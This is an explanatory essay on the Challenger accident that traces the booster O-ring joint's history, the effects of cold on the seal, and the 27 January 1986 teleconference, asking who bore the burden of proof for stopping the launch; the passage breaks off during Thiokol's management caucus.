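# The Challenger launch decision and the burden of proof for stopping

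## The shuttle booster joint and the meaning of burden of proof

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard: the astronauts Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik and Ronald McNair, the satellite engineer Gregory Jarvis, and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who was going to teach from orbit. It was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth flight. The temperature at the launch site was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch. President Reagan appointed a commission of inquiry under the former Secretary of State William Rogers. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss to a leaking joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Burning gas escaped through the joint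 and weakened or pierced the large fuel tank beside it. The tank's hydrogen and oxygen burned in a fireball, and the force of the air tore the orbiter apart.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster motors, advised NASA against launching in such cold, but their managers reversed the advice within hours. Two of the Thiokol people involved later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when their usual job was to prove it safe. Their complaint is about the burden of proof, meaning who has to supply the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough. Judging whether they were right requires understanding what they were trying to prove, which depended on how a rubber ring behaves in the first half second of a rocket firing.

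### The booster and its field joints

Two solid-fuel boosters flanked the shuttle's tank and supplied about 80 percent of the thrust at liftoff. They burned for two minutes, dropped away and came down by parachute for reuse. The Rogers Commission noted that the crew had no survivable way to abort while the boosters burned. Anyone who doubted a booster therefore had to persuade others before launch.

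Each motor was a steel tube about 12 feet across and nearly 116 feet long. Thiokol made the motors in Utah and NASA launched them from Florida, so the company cast the fuel in four segments and sent them across the country by rail. Workers at the launch site stacked the segments and closed the three joints between them. Engineers called these field joints, to distinguish them from the factory joints that Thiokol closed before shipping. The lowest field joint on the right booster was the one that failed.

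At each field joint, a steel tongue (the tang) on the rim of the upper segment fit into a groove (the clevis) on the rim of the lower one, and 177 steel pins locked the two together. The joint relied on two rubber O-rings to keep gas from leaking out. Each was a little over a quarter of an inch thick and ran around the booster in the narrow gap between tang and clevis. The primary O-ring was nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary sat behind it as a backup. Putty filled the space on the fuel side to keep heat off the rubber.

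The joint sealed only if gas pressure pushed the squeezed O-ring into place. At ignition, the rising pressure drove the putty outward, the putty compressed the air in front of it like a piston, and the air forced the primary O-ring across its groove and into the gap. If the primary failed, the pressure would in theory seat the secondary in the same way.

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its firing pressure and found that the pressure opened the joint. Thiokol's designers had expected it to clamp the joint tighter. Dunar and Waring explain in *Power to Explore*, the official history of the NASA center that oversaw the boosters, that the thin case walls bulged outward while the thicker, stiffer joint resisted, which bent the tang and the inner side of the clevis apart. This effect, which engineers named joint rotation, widened the gap just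 as the ring had to fill it.

After the accident, the Rogers Commission put the widening in the failed joint at up to 0.029 inches (0.7 mm) at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. The timing mattered more than the distance. The gap began to open at ignition, opened fastest after 200 to 300 milliseconds and reached its full width at about 600, so ideally the gas would seat the primary ring within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds. This had to happen in six field joints at once on every launch. Losing the primary ring late was the most dangerous kind of failure, because by then the secondary might also have lost contact with the metal. The Rogers Commission recounts that by the end of 1982 NASA's own booster managers had accepted that the secondary ring was no longer dependable once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

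### What cold does to the seal

A compressed rubber ring springs back more slowly when it is cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared the difference to pushing "a brick into a crack versus a sponge". In measurements made for the inquiry, a ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times as responsive as one at 30°F (−1°C). The coldest part of the failed joint was at 28°F at launch, give or take five degrees.

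Counterintuitively, a tight fit made the joint harder to seal. The average gap in that joint was only about 0.004 inches, so the ring was squashed against three walls of its groove and the gas had no room to get behind it and push. A warm ring recovers its round shape as the gap opens, which lets the gas in, but a cold ring stays flat. When investigators built small test rigs with the same 0.004-inch gap, the rings failed to seal at 25°F, sealed only marginally at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently without a leak only at 55°F. With a starting gap of 0.020 inches, most rings sealed even at 25°F. However, the rigs held the gap uniform all the way round, which a real booster does not, and nobody had these results on 27 January.

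Cold was only part of the explanation. In one pair of tests, the putty held back the pressure for about half a second at 75°F and for 1.9 seconds at 20°F, by which time the gap would have been fully open. About seven inches of rain had fallen on the shuttle while it stood on the pad, and water in the joint could have frozen and unseated the secondary ring. The Rogers Commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, dimensions, materials, reuse and launch loads. Other joints on the same vehicle were about as tight and as cold, and nobody knows whether gas damaged them as well. Even in hindsight, cold seems to have made a failure much more likely but not certain, and a danger of that kind is hard to prove in advance.

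Engineers used two terms for the damage they found when they took recovered boosters apart. *Erosion* is hot gas burning away the O-ring. *Blow-by* is hot gas getting past the ring before it seals, which leaves soot in the grease behind it. The design allowed for neither, since Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. Both had occurred on earlier flights, and the night before the launch the two sides argued about whether they were related to temperature.

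On launch day, cameras recorded a puff of gray smoke from the joint 0.678 seconds into the flight, then eight more, each blacker than the last, over the next two seconds, roughly in step with the flexing of the joint. The smoke then stopped, and a flame appeared at about 58 seconds. The Commission raised the possibility that debris from the burning fuel had plugged the leak until wind and steering forces shook the debris loose.

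### Who was involved

NASA divided responsibility for the shuttle among three field centers. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the boosters, the fuel tank and the main engines, so Thiokol answered to Marshall. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled the shuttle and launched it. Headquarters in Washington oversaw all three.

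Before each flight a series of meetings, the Flight Readiness Review, climbed through four levels, which NASA numbered from the top down:

- **Level IV:** the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready.
- **Level III:** the project managers at the field centers reviewed those certificates.
- **Level II:** the program manager at Johnson, Arnold Aldrich, took in the certifications for every part of the shuttle.
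- **Level I:** the associate administrator for space flight at headquarters, Jesse Moore, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

Challenger's final review took place on 15 January. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before a launch, and its members were supposed to report anything new. On paper, this was a system for proving readiness. The argument on 27 January was between levels IV and III, and Aldrich and Moore testified that they did not know of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

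Nine people recur in what follows.

| Person | Employer, and place that evening | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly | Thiokol, Utah | Engineer on the company's seal task force |
| Arnold Thompson | Thiokol, Utah | Supervisor of rocket motor cases |
| Robert Lund | Thiokol, Utah | Vice president for engineering |
| Joe Kilminster | Thiokol, Utah | Vice president for the booster programs, who signed the company's readiness papers |
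| Jerald Mason | Thiokol, Utah | Senior vice president over the Utah operation |
| Allan McDonald | Thiokol, at Kennedy | Director of the motor project and the company's senior man at the launch site |
| Lawrence Mulloy | Marshall, at Kennedy | Manager of the booster project |
| Stanley Reinartz | Marshall, at Kennedy | Manager of the Shuttle Projects Office and Mulloy's boss |
| George Hardy | Marshall, Huntsville | Deputy director of science and engineering |

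### Burden, standard and default

The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply convincing evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so the defendant can be acquitted without testifying or calling any witnesses. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil suits require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The *default* is the outcome if nobody proves anything, which in a criminal court is acquittal.

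The burden of proof is distinct from the standard of proof, and confusing the two muddles the Challenger argument. A launch manager could tell worried engineers that they need only raise a reasonable doubt about safety to get a delay. The engineers would then carry the burden, but the standard would be low. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that it had been up to them to prove the launch unsafe "beyond a shadow of a doubt". By that account, the engineers carried the burden and also had to meet a stricter standard than the one used in a murder trial.

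There are also two ways to get the answer wrong. A *false alarm* means stopping something that would have gone safely, and a *missed danger* means proceeding with something that then causes the harm. If we treat prison as a way of stopping people, convicting an innocent person is a false alarm, and freeing a guilty person who then hurts someone is a missed danger. Criminal courts accept many missed dangers to have fewer false alarms because they consider jailing the innocent worse.

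For a shuttle launch, by contrast, a missed danger seems worse than a false alarm. A false alarm on 28 January would have meant one more delay to a mission that NASA had already postponed three times and scrubbed once. The missed danger killed seven people and destroyed an orbiter. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to fly, but not to hold every flight until every doubt is gone, because then no shuttle would ever have flown.

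The evidence that evening consisted of some damaged rings from earlier flights and some laboratory figures on how slowly cold rubber recovers. No one had tested a complete joint at the forecast temperature. If the rule is to fly only when someone shows that the joint will hold, the shuttle stays on the pad. The shuttle flies on the same evidence if the rule is to stop the launch only when someone shows that the joint will fail, even though nobody has changed their mind about the rubber. In this example, the outcome depends entirely on which side must supply the proof. It is harder to say how far that applies to the real decision and to others like it.

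The people who lost the argument have little doubt about where the burden of proof lay. Lund told the inquiry, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Forty years later Brian Russell, a Thiokol program manager who had worked on the joints, went further in an NPR story that Michigan Public (2026) carried: "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe." Taken literally, that is too strong, because a leak in a full-size joint test-fired at 28°F would have been pretty good proof. But Russell explained that one would have to show that the joint was going to fail, which is much harder than showing that it was unsafe. Anyone would call a joint with a one-in-ten chance of killing the crew unsafe, even though it would hold nine times out of ten.

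Marshall's managers remembered it differently. Dunar and Waring argue in *Power to Explore* that the Commission oversimplified events by dismissing what Marshall's people told it. The managers said they had studied the joint for years and concluded that it was not hazardous. If that is right, they may never have meant to demand proof of danger, because they believed they already had proof of safety. Boisjoly would still have faced much the same demand, because people who think a question is settled see a late objection as a new claim that the objector has to support.

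## Why launching was already the default by 27 January 1986

NASA's procedures put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, but for nine years the safety of the booster joint was hard to prove. Each time a problem came up, somebody wrote down a reason to fly anyway, and that reason became the starting point for deciding on the next flight. *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Rogers Commission report's chapter on the joint's past, reconstructs these decisions from memos, review charts and testimony.

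### Marshall objects, Thiokol defends

The first people to call the joint unacceptable worked for NASA. When the joint opened under pressure in a 1977 test, Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause much trouble and scheduled no further tests of it. In October 1977, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, and John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid motor branch, signed them. In the first, from January 1978, they called proper sealing "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". A copy of the second, written a year later, went to George Hardy, who then managed the booster project. Investigators found no reply to Miller and no sign that Thiokol ever saw either memo.

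In 1980 a committee NASA had set up to check the shuttle's fitness to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with propellant at average temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests were enough, and cited seven successful ground firings. The committee's propulsion panel accepted the certification that September.

The successful test firings were weaker evidence of the joint's safety than they seemed, because Thiokol had fired the motors lying on their sides, after technicians had smoothed out the putty. More importantly, the firings didn't answer Ray and Miller's objection that the joint broke accepted design standards. But they made that objection harder to press, because anyone raising it now had to explain why nothing had gone wrong.

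### A backup that no longer counted

NASA graded each part of the shuttle by what would happen if it failed. In November 1980 it classified the field joint as Criticality 1R, the category for parts that had a backup but whose total failure could destroy the vehicle. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary failed late in ignition. On 17 December 1982 Marshall removed the R, making the joint Criticality 1, which meant that a single failure could kill the crew.

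That conflicted with a 1977 program requirement that shuttle systems survive a failure and still end the mission safely. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver of the requirement for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Arnold Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection, and recalled the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

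Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed in the backup, with some basis. They thought the secondary ring would fail only in a joint with an unlucky combination of dimensions, and only after the first fraction of a second. But Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle program at Johnson, admitted to the Commission that he knew of no flight experience that showed the backup working. In February 1985, more than two years after the reclassification, the top-level readiness review still accepted O-ring damage, citing "redundancy" as one reason.

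### Damage inside the data base

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that 0.053 inches of a primary O-ring had burned away. No recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion in a field joint. Yet nobody raised the damage at the top-level review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

When erosion recurred in February 1984, Thiokol filed a report. Its engineers calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion, about 5 percent more, still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. Marshall therefore recorded that the damage was no constraint on future launches. At the hearings, Mulloy described a margin of two and a half, which he got by comparing the worst erosion yet seen (0.053 inches) with a later test in which a ring survived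 a cut of 0.125 inches. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, reminded him that the flight reviews had relied on the 5 percent margin.

Mission 51-C flew in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this blow-by more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight. It concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to the review at Marshall, but headquarters received a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

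By then reviewers were comparing new damage with damage from earlier flights, which they called the data base. If new damage fell within it, they treated the damage as expected and no longer tracked it as an anomaly. Every bad flight enlarged the data base, so the standard for acceptable damage kept shifting. The flight of October 1985 had blow-by in two field joints and erosion in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor. Nobody mentioned any of it at the next flight's top-level review.

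### The constraint and its waivers

One event fell outside the data base. In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from mission 51-B, flown that April, and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had also eroded the secondary ring. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint.

Under Marshall's written definition, an open problem this serious was a launch constraint, which blocked launches until someone fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur on the flight in question. This clearly placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He described it to the Commission more loosely, as a requirement to present data at the readiness review on whether the latest damage was within experience and whether the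 old analysis still held.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint as well. She suggested that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joint. Mulloy answered that field joints already got the stronger leak check that Marshall had adopted for the nozzle joint. In the leak check, workers pumped air between the two rings before each launch to see whether they held. Marshall had concluded that at 100 pounds per square inch (psi) the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so it raised the nozzle check to 200 psi, which would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring.

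The stronger check could also contribute to ring damage, because air that blew through the putty left holes that could focus hot gas on the ring at ignition. Inspectors had found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights. After the check went to 200 psi, more than half the missions had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. Brian Russell and Mulloy both testified that they had understood the connection. They had accepted more damage in return for better proof that the rings were in place, which was defensible only if the damage was harmless.

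The constraint did not come up at the final review for Challenger's last flight, mission 51-L. In December 1985 Allan McDonald, who would argue against the launch seven weeks later, had asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although he noted that a full fix was some way off. Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." An entry of 23 January 1986 marked the problems closed. Mulloy called that a clerical error and said it was why the constraint was not raised at the review. His explanation fits the dates poorly, because the final review took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry. Perhaps an earlier entry, noting Thiokol's request, had been enough to take the problem off the list.

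### Boisjoly's memo

On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, about the failed nozzle joint. He said the company had mistakenly accepted a policy of flying "without fear of failure" while it studied ways to reduce erosion. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", because the secondary ring might be unable to follow the opening gap. He warned that a failure would cause loss of life, and he feared losing the launch pad along with the flight.

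In his memo, rightly famous as a warning, Boisjoly asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem, with the field joint as its top priority. He did not ask Thiokol to stop flying in the meantime. Lund announced a task force three weeks later, the day after Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters. In their charts, the managers called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and said it was safe to keep flying as long as the joints passed the 200-psi check and met two other conditions.

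Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system at Thiokol, opened a report to McDonald that October with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told his colleagues on the task force but, he testified, did not tell "the right people". So even the most worried engineers usually proposed fixing the joint while the shuttle kept flying. The Commission found that management never called for grounding the shuttle.

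### Survival as evidence

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), named this pattern the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers find something the design did not allow for and treat it as a possible danger. They study it and formally accept the risk. After the shuttle returns safely, they come to expect the deviation, and when a slightly worse one appears, they judge it against the new baseline. Nobody has to break a rule or hide anything, and Vaughan interprets the launch decision itself as another instance of the pattern.

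The record supports Vaughan's point that Thiokol's engineers supplied much of the reasoning for flying with damaged rings, which is easy to miss when the story is told as engineers against managers. I think her account fits 1984 better than the summer of 1985, when Marshall imposed a launch constraint and Thiokol formed a task force. By then many people thought the damage was abnormal, but they kept flying the shuttle.

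The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared the argument from past flights to Russian roulette in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Erosion meant that the joint was doing something its makers had neither planned for nor understood. Until they understood it, they could not rule out that the next flight would be much worse.

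Officials had noted that the erosion on 51-C went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman was especially scornful of that phrase. He argued that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load a bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He thought the formula for predicting erosion was no better, because it came from a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the predicted value.

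He also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The program's first 24 flights, all successful, supported the managers' figure only slightly more than the engineers', because a program with a 1 in 100 risk per flight gets through 24 flights about 79 percent of the time, and one with a 1 in 100,000 risk almost always does. The flights did count against a very unreliable joint, since one with a 1 in 5 chance of failing on each flight would survive 24 flights only about once in 200 tries. But none of those flights had launched with joints nearly as cold as Challenger's.

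The habit of treating near misses as successes may not have been peculiar to the shuttle program. Dillon and Tinsley tested it experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), defining a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed.

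In a second set of experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made participants feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. This explanation fits Marshall better than ignorance does, because its managers knew the erosion figures well. However, judging an imaginary project is very different from certifying a real booster, and the experiments cannot show what Mulloy or Hardy felt.

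How people interpret a near miss also seems to matter. The security writer Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate a danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. After mission 51-C, Boisjoly saw soot beyond a primary ring and thought the joint had come close to failing, while the reviewers interpreted the same flight as one in which the joint had held.

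### Certified ready

Joe Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate for the 51-L boosters on 9 January 1986, and he and Mulloy signed a further endorsement on the 15th. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, its chapter on the launch decision, notes that neither document mentioned the O-rings. Nothing else in several inches of readiness paperwork mentioned them either. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the problem and that the reviews would show it, but the Commission found no mention of it in the 51-L reviews.

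Aldrich and Jesse Moore, who ran the two highest levels of review, did not know about the constraint or its six waivers. But the Commission judged that the August 1985 briefing to Headquarters had contained enough detail to require a fix before the next flight.

On 23 January Moore declared 51-L ready, subject to some remaining work. After that, anyone worried about the joint had to get a decision reversed, mostly with evidence the program had already considered. The blow-by on 51-C was the best flight evidence that cold was dangerous, but Thiokol itself had called that condition acceptable eleven months earlier. The only new fact on 27 January was the forecast. An engineer had to explain overnight why damage that had been acceptable at 53°F would become unacceptable in the twenties.

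### No limit for a cold joint

With a written temperature limit, the engineers might not have had to make that argument. The Launch Commit Criteria, NASA's list of conditions for holding or reconsidering a launch, set no minimum temperature for the booster joints. Thiokol had measured in 1985 how slowly cold O-rings recover their shape, but nobody turned the measurements into a limit. When Thiokol briefed Marshall on O-ring erosion that September, it did not mention temperature.

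McDonald understood the 40°F figure in the motor's requirements to mean that Thiokol had to qualify the whole motor for temperatures from 40 to 90°F, and he doubted that the company had done so. Mulloy took it as a lower limit on the propellant's average temperature, which was comfortably above that at 55°F. McDonald thought this reading "asinine" because so much propellant insulates itself so well that hours of extreme cold would barely change its average temperature, however cold the rubber at the edge became.

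The launch criteria did cover weather in the area where ships recovered the spent boosters. On the night of 27 January, conditions there were outside the limits, so Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss the possible loss of parachutes and other booster parts, but he did not mention the O-rings. He later explained that Thiokol's concern did not violate any launch criterion or require a waiver, so he thought it should be handled at his own level. He also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new criterion on the eve of a launch, which was literally true.

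At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January, the Mission Management Team scrubbed that day's launch because of crosswinds, without requiring anyone to prove that the wind would bring down the shuttle. The team then asked everyone involved whether they knew of any obstacle to launching the next morning, and nobody on the booster side reported one.

The Mission Management Team met again at two o'clock, with temperatures in the low twenties forecast for about eleven hours. Members worried that the cold would freeze the water drains, the fire suppression system, and the emergency eyewash and showers. They decided to switch on heaters in the orbiter, go ahead with the countdown and begin fueling, and they agreed that anyone who found a problem should call. At about half past two, in Utah, Ebeling heard the forecast and called Boisjoly and several other engineers into a meeting.

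## The teleconference, step by step

NASA had raised the question that led to Ebeling's meeting. At about one o'clock Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold, and about what it had said after the cold flight of January 1985. The manager telephoned Utah, and Thiokol's engineers spent the rest of the day working out an answer.

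Nobody recorded the calls that followed. Most of what we know comes from the notes and testimony that participants gave the Rogers Commission in February 1986, when they already knew how the flight had ended. They broadly agree on the order of events but disagree about tone, who asked for what, and how many engineers opposed the launch. All times here are Eastern, two hours ahead of Utah.

### The afternoon

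Ebeling's meeting lasted an hour. The engineers were working from a forecast low of 18°F, and Ebeling recalled that they were adamant, because "we were way below our data base". At about four o'clock he phoned McDonald, who was staying with a colleague near the launch site. McDonald got a better forecast, with a low of 22°F at around six in the morning and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38.

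McDonald told Ebeling to bring in Lund because he thought engineers, not program managers, should make the decision. He also wanted the engineers to recommend a specific launch temperature and give their reasons. That request shaped the evening because the engineers would have to defend more than an objection to launching on one freezing morning. A minimum temperature would apply to every flight, and Mulloy later attacked it on those grounds.

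The first conference call began at 5:45 without McDonald or Mulloy. Thiokol's engineers explained their worries orally because NASA had no charts yet. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy at Marshall, thought they were recommending a delay, but Reinartz thought they were raising questions that the right people should look into. Mason, who was in another meeting, later testified that the company had not yet reached a conclusion.

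Lovingood suggested that Marshall's director, William Lucas, and its head of science and engineering, James Kingsbury, join the next call. At about 6:30 he phoned Reinartz and said that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and that Reinartz should warn Aldrich, the program manager in Houston. Reinartz and Mulloy visited Lucas and Kingsbury at their motel at about seven and described the concern. Reinartz did not recall mentioning Lovingood's suggestion, and Lucas heard nothing more until the next morning. Reinartz later confirmed to a member of the Commission that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

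### The charts

The main call linked about 30 people in Utah, Huntsville and Florida by voice only. The organizers had planned it for 8:15, but Thiokol's engineers were still preparing charts, some by hand, and faxing them as they went. Mulloy said the call started at 8:45. In the notes he gave the Rogers Commission, McDonald wrote that it started just before nine and that the page of conclusions did not reach Florida until about 9:30.

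Boisjoly presented a chart that he had taken unchanged from the August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters. It divided the first 600 milliseconds of ignition into three periods, according to how well the secondary O-ring could back up the primary:

- **0 to 170 milliseconds:** the secondary ring could still be expected to seal.
- **170 to 330 milliseconds:** it was less likely to seal.
- **330 to 600 milliseconds:** it probably would not seal.

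In August this had been part of the case for continuing to fly, because the primary ring normally sealed in the first period, while the backup still worked. Boisjoly now used the same chart to argue for waiting. On a second, handwritten chart he wrote that cold would harden the ring, reduce the squeeze on it, and thicken the grease it had to move through. If these effects delayed the seal into the second period, hot gas could be eroding the primary ring just as the backup was becoming unreliable.

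His evidence from flight was mission 51-C, the cold launch of January 1985. He had inspected those joints himself and found grease "black just like coal" between the two rings, along an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in another.

Some of Thiokol's other data helped less. The rubber became about ten percent harder as it cooled from 50 to 30°F, but nobody knew how much longer the harder ring would take to seal. In two small-scale tests at 30°F, the engineers had detected no gas leaking past a ring. Thiokol was wary of relying on this result because the gap in the test rig was fixed and didn't open as it did in a real joint.

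The company calculated that the rings would be about 29°F at launch. Lund presented the recommendation to wait until the rings reached at least 53°F, their temperature on 51-C. His reason, as he told investigators, was that "we just don't know how much further we can go", not that the joint would fail at 52°F. Boisjoly remembered the recommendation as unanimous, and Mason agreed that everyone at Thiokol supported it at that point.

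### NASA's challenges

During the presentation someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, because he had no data, but he knew the cold was "away from goodness". He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more measurements of how cold rings spring back, and he said so on the call.

Someone else pointed out that mission 61-A, launched in October 1985 with its rings at 75°F, also had blow-by. If hot gas got past the rings on a warm day too, perhaps temperature was not the cause. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C was much blacker and covered a wider arc. When somebody again asked for data to support this, he had only what was already on the charts.

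There was also a ground test firing in 36°F air that showed no blow-by. McDonald told the group not to rely on it, because the putty had been smoothed by hand and the motor had stood in a building heated to at least 70°F until about six hours before the test. Thiokol calculated that the motor's O-rings had cooled only to 47°F.

Mulloy then asked Kilminster, who officially gave him Thiokol's recommendations, what he recommended. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice. Mulloy replied that nothing in the charts changed the existing reasons for flying. NASA had accepted since 1982 that the joint might have only one working seal. He argued that even if the cold completely disabled the primary ring, the secondary was already in position and would seal before the joint opened.

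Sally Ride pointed out a serious flaw in this argument at the Rogers Commission's 14 February hearing. NASA had reclassified the joint because nobody could count on the secondary ring. Mulloy agreed but said he had based his judgment on Thiokol's engineering data.

Mulloy also objected to the 53°F limit. According to McDonald's notes, Mulloy complained that nobody could set a new launch criterion at that stage, that NASA would never reach its planned 24 launches a year, and that it might never launch from Vandenberg, the Air Force base in California. Reinartz added that he had thought the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F, which a 53°F limit would contradict.

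The best-known remark of the evening is Mulloy's "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words, but he couldn't remember when, and he believed that only the people in the room at Kennedy had heard them. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, was less alarmed and said mornings would probably be warm enough by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. But it was fair for Mulloy to ask whether it was logical that the shuttle had to be at 53°F to fly. If the shuttle did have to be that warm, NASA had a much bigger problem than one postponed mission.

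Reinartz asked Hardy for his opinion. McDonald and Boisjoly remembered Hardy saying he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation. Hardy remembered saying he was "somewhat appalled", referring to how Thiokol had interpreted some of the data. But he also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection, which Mulloy, McDonald, Boisjoly and Mason all confirmed.

Hardy's promise gave Thiokol an effective veto. Kilminster had already said no and needed only to repeat it, even if Thiokol had not won the argument about soot or convinced Mulloy. Mason later answered "Yes, sir" when Rogers asked whether he had fully realized that he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision to launch.

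### The caucus

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. McDonald first told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data. When he testified again on 25 February, he could no longer say whether NASA had asked or the company had volunteered. Mulloy denied giving any such direction. Lund remembered NASA rejecting his reasoning and asking the company to consider some other thoughts. He said Hardy's comment had made him wonder what he had missed.

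Just before Thiokol muted its line, McDonald, who opposed the launch, said that cold was bad for both O-rings but worse for the primary. The leak check before launch pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove, so it had to move across before it could seal, but pushed the secondary to the correct side. He wanted the engineers to consider this when choosing a minimum temperature. Hardy took the comment as support for launching. Mason testified that it was the main reason for the caucus, because Thiokol had not actively considered the point before. McDonald later called it a "good news-bad news comment" and conceded that he had never said during the call that he opposed the launch.

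In Utah, about ten engineers met with four managers: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran Thiokol's space division. Boisjoly testified that Mason began by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson could not understand why the recommendation was in doubt and explained the effects of cold again. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table with a pad of paper and tried to sketch the joint, but stopped when he realized he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly went up with photographs of the sooty joints and argued that they showed a difference between cold and warm flights, but he also stopped when he saw nobody was listening.

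Mason remembered a free and open discussion that had brought out a stronger case for flying. Since the temperature data were inconclusive, he said, the managers had assumed that cold would slow the primary ring and asked what would happen then. One argument for flying was that the erosion seen on 51-C left a safety factor of three, a claim Feynman later scorned. The other was that if the primary ring failed anyway, the secondary was already in position.

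That argument was more careful than ignoring the cold, but it depended on the same backup as Mulloy's. Ride told Mason that she did not think the rules allowed him to count on it. He answered that he couldn't say whether it was proper, only what they had done. In the managers' favor, McDonald testified that a search of past flights had found only one joint whose dimensions were bad enough to lose the backup. But he also pointed out that nobody had allowed for the effect of cold when working out which dimensions were dangerous.

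Mason decided that the group was not going to agree, so he polled only the managers. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. All four managers agreed to recommend launch. Mason later explained that Thiokol had no data on how long a cold ring would take to move, so the decision required judgment instead of a calculation. Rogers asked whether he had pressured a subordinate to change his mind. "Well, I hope not," Mason said, "but it could be interpreted that way."

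It is unclear how many engineers still objected. Mason and Lund guessed on 14 February that the engineers had split about evenly, with five or six on each side. Boisjoly insisted that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching, before or after the caucus. Both accounts could be true, because Mason was estimating the views of people who had said little. When Feynman asked Lund to name the company's best seal experts, Lund named four. The first two, Boisjoly and Thompson, had opposed the launch. Of the other two, Jack Kapp had told Lund after the meeting that he would have made the same decision as the managers, and Lund didn't know what Jerry Burns thought.

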